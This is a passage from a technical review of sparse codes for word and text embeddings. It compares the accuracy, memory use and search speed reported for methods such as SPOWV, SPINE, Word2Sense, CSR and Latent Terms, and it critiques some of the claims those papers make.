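Suppose a linear classifier gives a text the score w · x, where x is the text's average dense vector and w holds the weights. Since x is approximately Da, where a is the text's average code, the score is approximately w · Da, or (Dᵀw) · a. Apart from reconstruction error, a linear classifier on the codes can therefore match any linear classifier on the dense vectors, but a linear classifier on the dense vectors can't match every linear classifier on the codes.

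For example, an embedding might have one number per word: 1 for "superb", −1 for "dire", and 0 for "table" and "chair". The task is to separate texts that express opinions from neutral ones. A text with "superb" and "dire" has an average of 0, the same as a text with "table" and "chair". Non-negative coding with the atoms 1 and −1 turns "superb" into (1, 0), "dire" into (0, 1), and the other two words into (0, 0). The averages are now (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which a linear classifier can tell apart. Less information cancels out in the average, although the codes contain no new information about any word.

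SPOWV's results fit this explanation. The two shortest inputs gained most, and accuracy with GloVe rose as the code got longer, up to 3,000 dimensions. However, the two shortest inputs were also the weakest, so they had the most room for improvement.

The two simple rules that make dense vectors discrete without lengthening them averaged 69.0 and 69.8, compared with 71.0 for the original dense vectors and 75.2 for SPOWV. Discrete values alone evidently don't help. But the rules also use no dictionary, so SPOWV's advantage over them could come from its greater length, from sparse coding, or from both.

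A better control would lengthen the dense vectors without making them sparse. One could multiply each GloVe vector by a random matrix to get 3,000 numbers, then apply a nonlinear function such as tanh to each number. (Without the nonlinear function, a linear classifier could do nothing with the longer vectors that it couldn't do with the originals.) If these vectors also scored about 79, their length would explain the gain, and sparsity would only help readability. If they scored about 76, the gain would come from sparse coding itself. The SPOWV, SPINE and Word2Sense papers don't include this control.

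### SPINE's results depend on the input

Subramanian and colleagues used nearly the same tasks, but chose among logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. They measured similarity on the 294 WS-353 pairs for which they had both words. SPOWV and SPINE both had 1,000 dimensions.

| Task | GloVe | SPOWV | SPINE | word2vec | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
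| Questions | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Sports | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Religion | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Computers | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Noun phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| Similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

(The second and third columns of scores start from GloVe, and the last two start from word2vec.)

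SPINE did better than the dense vectors on six of the seven tasks with GloVe, but on only three with word2vec. Its average gain in classification was 3.1 points with GloVe and 0.5 with word2vec. The abstract's claim that SPINE outperforms popular embeddings is therefore too broad.

SPOWV did better than SPINE on five of the seven tasks when both started from word2vec, although people found its dimensions much harder to read. More readable dimensions do not seem to make a code more accurate.

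Subramanian and colleagues suggest that sparse codes help because they represent important properties directly, which lets a classifier reach the best weights more efficiently. This is a weak explanation for logistic regression, because its objective is convex and standard training finds the best weights for dense vectors too. Code length is again a simpler explanation, since SPINE turns 300 numbers into 1,000.

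### The rerun in the Word2Sense paper

Panigrahi and colleagues reran the classification tasks with SPINE's evaluation code. They trained their own 500-dimensional word2vec vectors and used them as the input to SPOWV and SPINE.

| Task | word2vec | SPOWV | SPINE | Word2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81.2 | 81.6 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| Questions | 96.9 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| Sports, as printed | 82.6 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
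| Religion, as printed | 97.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 96.5 |
| Computers | 83.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Noun phrases | 68.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 | 69.3 |

SPINE did worse than word2vec on five of the six tasks, while SPOWV and Word2Sense each did better on five. But several of these leads are tiny. SPOWV leads by 0.1 points on noun phrases, and Word2Sense leads by the same amount on questions.

The sports and religion rows appear to be swapped. In the two earlier papers, no score on religion was above 89%, and every score on sports was at least 92% except those of the dense multilingual vectors, the document-context vectors and the codes made from the document-context vectors. Here the high scores are in the religion row. Swapping the labels would not change how many tasks each method wins, but it would affect any score quoted for either task.

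SPINE may have done worse here because of its settings. Panigrahi and colleagues used the recommended settings, which Subramanian and colleagues had chosen for different vectors with 300 numbers. The new vectors have 500 numbers, so SPINE's 1,000 hidden units only double their length. Its noise level and sparsity target may also have suited them badly. Whatever the reason, SPINE's gains in classification do not carry over reliably to other inputs, and they carry over less often than SPOWV's.

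### Similarity usually gets slightly worse

On WS-353, SPINE lost 2.1 points compared with GloVe and 5.6 compared with word2vec. SPOWV lost almost nothing with GloVe but 4.7 points with word2vec. Panigrahi and colleagues report that neither method beat word2vec on similarity. Guillot and colleagues found mostly the same in their British-corpus experiments, though SPINE did better than word2vec on one of their three test sets.

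Word2Sense came closer to the dense vectors. Panigrahi and colleagues compared it with word2vec on nine sets of ratings, using a measure for comparing probability distributions in place of cosine similarity. These are four of the results:

| Test set | word2vec | Word2Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.365 | 0.374 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.393 | 0.388 |
| MEN | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough | 0.824 | 0.790 |

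Word2Sense was ahead on two sets and behind on seven. Panigrahi and colleagues say it was within 2% on the sets where it was behind, but the gap was larger on three of them. The largest gap was 3.4 points, on the Rubenstein and Goodenough set, which has only 65 pairs.

Word2Sense is more useful when context matters. Its correlation with human ratings of word pairs shown in sentences rose from 0.644 to 0.670 after it adjusted the codes to the context, while word2vec reached 0.651 without using context. On the SemEval test of grouping texts by sense, Word2Sense with two clusters had a V-measure of 6.7 and an F-score of 59.2, both slightly better than the scores for the atoms of Arora and colleagues.

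The difference between classification and similarity results makes sense. If sparse coding gives two similar words different active dimensions, their cosine similarity falls, whereas a classifier can learn weights that compensate.

### Do sparse codes save memory and time?

A sparse code can take more memory than a dense vector. A dense GloVe vector has 300 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 1,200 bytes. A sparse code can be stored as only its active values and their positions. With at most 65,536 dimensions, a position fits in 2 bytes, so each active dimension takes 6 bytes, and the sparse code is smaller only if fewer than 200 dimensions are active.

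| Vectors | Active per word | Bytes per word |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 1,200 |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 270 | 1,620 |
| SPINE | about 150 | about 900 |
| Word2Sense | 75 | 450 |
| NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 51 | 306 |

SPOWV's codes are 91% zeros, but they take 35% more space than the GloVe vectors even when a program stores only the non-zero values and their positions. In this format, a code is smaller than a 300-number vector only if it has fewer than 200 active dimensions. If the program stores the zeros too, each code takes 12,000 bytes, ten times as much as a GloVe vector. Binary codes need no values, so 270 positions would take 540 bytes.

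Sparse codes have a clearer advantage in searching. To find a word's nearest neighbours among NNSE's 35,560 words using 300-number dense vectors, a program needs about 10.7 million multiplications. With NNSE, it can store a list of the active words for each dimension and read only the lists for the dimensions active in the word it is searching for. The average word has 51 active dimensions and the average dimension has 1,818 active words, so the program reads about 93,000 entries. The real number will be higher, because dimensions with long lists are active for more words, but the saving is still large.

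Averaging word vectors into a sentence vector removes much of this advantage in text classification. If each word of a 20-word sentence has non-zero values in 9% of its dimensions, chosen independently, about 85% of the dimensions are non-zero in the average. A SPOWV sentence vector would then have about 2,500 non-zero values, compared with 300 for GloVe.

### Recoding present-day text embeddings

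Search software now mostly uses neural networks that turn a whole passage into one dense vector, often with thousands of numbers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups converted such vectors into sparse codes, mainly so that searches would use fewer computing resources.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, introduced CSR (Contrastive Sparse Representation), an autoencoder that keeps the k largest activations, with an added contrastive loss that pushes the codes of different texts apart. They applied it to NV-Embed-V2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, and kept only 32 active dimensions. Each score below is an average over three datasets. The retrieval score (nDCG@10) measures how well a system places relevant documents among its first ten results.

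| Vectors | Active | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-V2 | 4,096 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 32 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| CSR | 32 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

At 6 bytes per active dimension, each text takes 192 bytes, compared with 16,384 for the dense vector. Searching was 37.6 times as fast. The paper's text gives a 61-fold speed-up, which does not match the times in its results. With the number of active dimensions fixed, searching became faster as the codes got longer, which would be expected if longer codes share fewer active dimensions by chance.

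Unlike SPOWV's, these codes lose some accuracy in classification. That fits the explanation based on length, because a classifier already has 4,096 numbers to work with. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, since these codes also have far fewer active dimensions than SPOWV's.

*CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more levels of sparsity and also measured sentence similarity. CSRv2 trains the whole embedding model along with the codes and uses labelled examples, such as questions paired with relevant documents. The results below are for e5-Mistral-7B. Search times are relative to CSRv2 with two active dimensions.

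| Vectors | Active | Classification | Similarity | Retrieval | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 80.67 | 84.11 | 49.35 | 306 |
| CSR | 64 | 79.50 | 82.10 | 45.22 | 14.9 |
| CSRv2 | 64 | 79.98 | 82.90 | 47.92 | 14.2 |
| CSR | 16 | 75.61 | 77.30 | 34.79 | 3.5 |
| CSRv2 | 16 | 77.79 | 79.94 | 43.38 | 3.5 |
| CSR | 2 | 52.50 | 62.93 | 16.14 | 1.0 |
| CSRv2 | 2 | 71.59 | 73.82 | 37.48 | 1.0 |

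With 64 active dimensions, the losses are small for classification and similarity. Retrieval scores fall most as the codes get sparser, perhaps because retrieval requires distinguishing finely between many documents on the same subject. The comparison slightly favors CSRv2, since Guo and colleagues trained it, but not the dense model, on the training data of these tasks. Shortening dense vectors instead of making them sparse works less well. Matryoshka training, which teaches a model to put the most useful information in its first numbers, scored 66.58 for classification and 44.11 for retrieval with 64 numbers.

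CSR does badly with two active dimensions partly because about 90% of its dimensions are never active. Guo and colleagues start training with 64 active dimensions and gradually lower the number, much as Makhzani and Frey did in 2013. This and the labelled examples reduce the share of unused dimensions to about 20%. *PUMA* (2026) also gradually lowers the number of active dimensions in codes for a model that represents images and text in the same space.

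### Searching by readable dimensions

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) wanted codes that people could both read and search. They trained sparse autoencoders on the SimLM vectors of 8.8 million web passages, with codes 32 times as long as the vectors. They measured retrieval with MRR@10, which scores each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if no correct passage is in the top ten, and averages the scores over all queries.

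| Method | MRR@10 | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matching words) | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE-max (learned word weights) | 0.340 | 2.60 GB |
| Codes, about 23 active per passage | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| Codes, about 65 active per passage | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM, dense | 0.411 | about 27 GB |

(The last size is calculated from 768 uncompressed numbers per passage.)

Training the autoencoder with 128 active dimensions instead of 32 made search more accurate but the dimensions harder to interpret. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activate a dimension and one intruder. It found the intruder 86% of the time with 32 active dimensions and 76% with 128. They also showed people the labels of a passage's active dimensions and asked them to pick that passage out of ten. People were right 94% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, which makes the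 task fairly easy.

Codes can sometimes beat the dense model they come from. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, recoded the vectors that a search model computes for each token, before it combines them into one vector per text. Each token gets 16 active dimensions out of 32,768. The method adds up the codes of a text and treats the dimensions like words in BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words. These are average nDCG@10 scores on 15 datasets:

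| Search model | Its usual scoring | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever and Nomic normally compare one vector per text, while GTE-ModernColBERT compares the separate token vectors. Latent Terms improved Contriever a lot and Nomic hardly at all, and it made GTE-ModernColBERT worse. This suggests that the gains come from recovering information lost when a text is reduced to one vector. Results on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose this weakness, support that explanation. Contriever found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results with its usual scoring and 51% with Latent Terms, though BM25 on the actual words found 95%.
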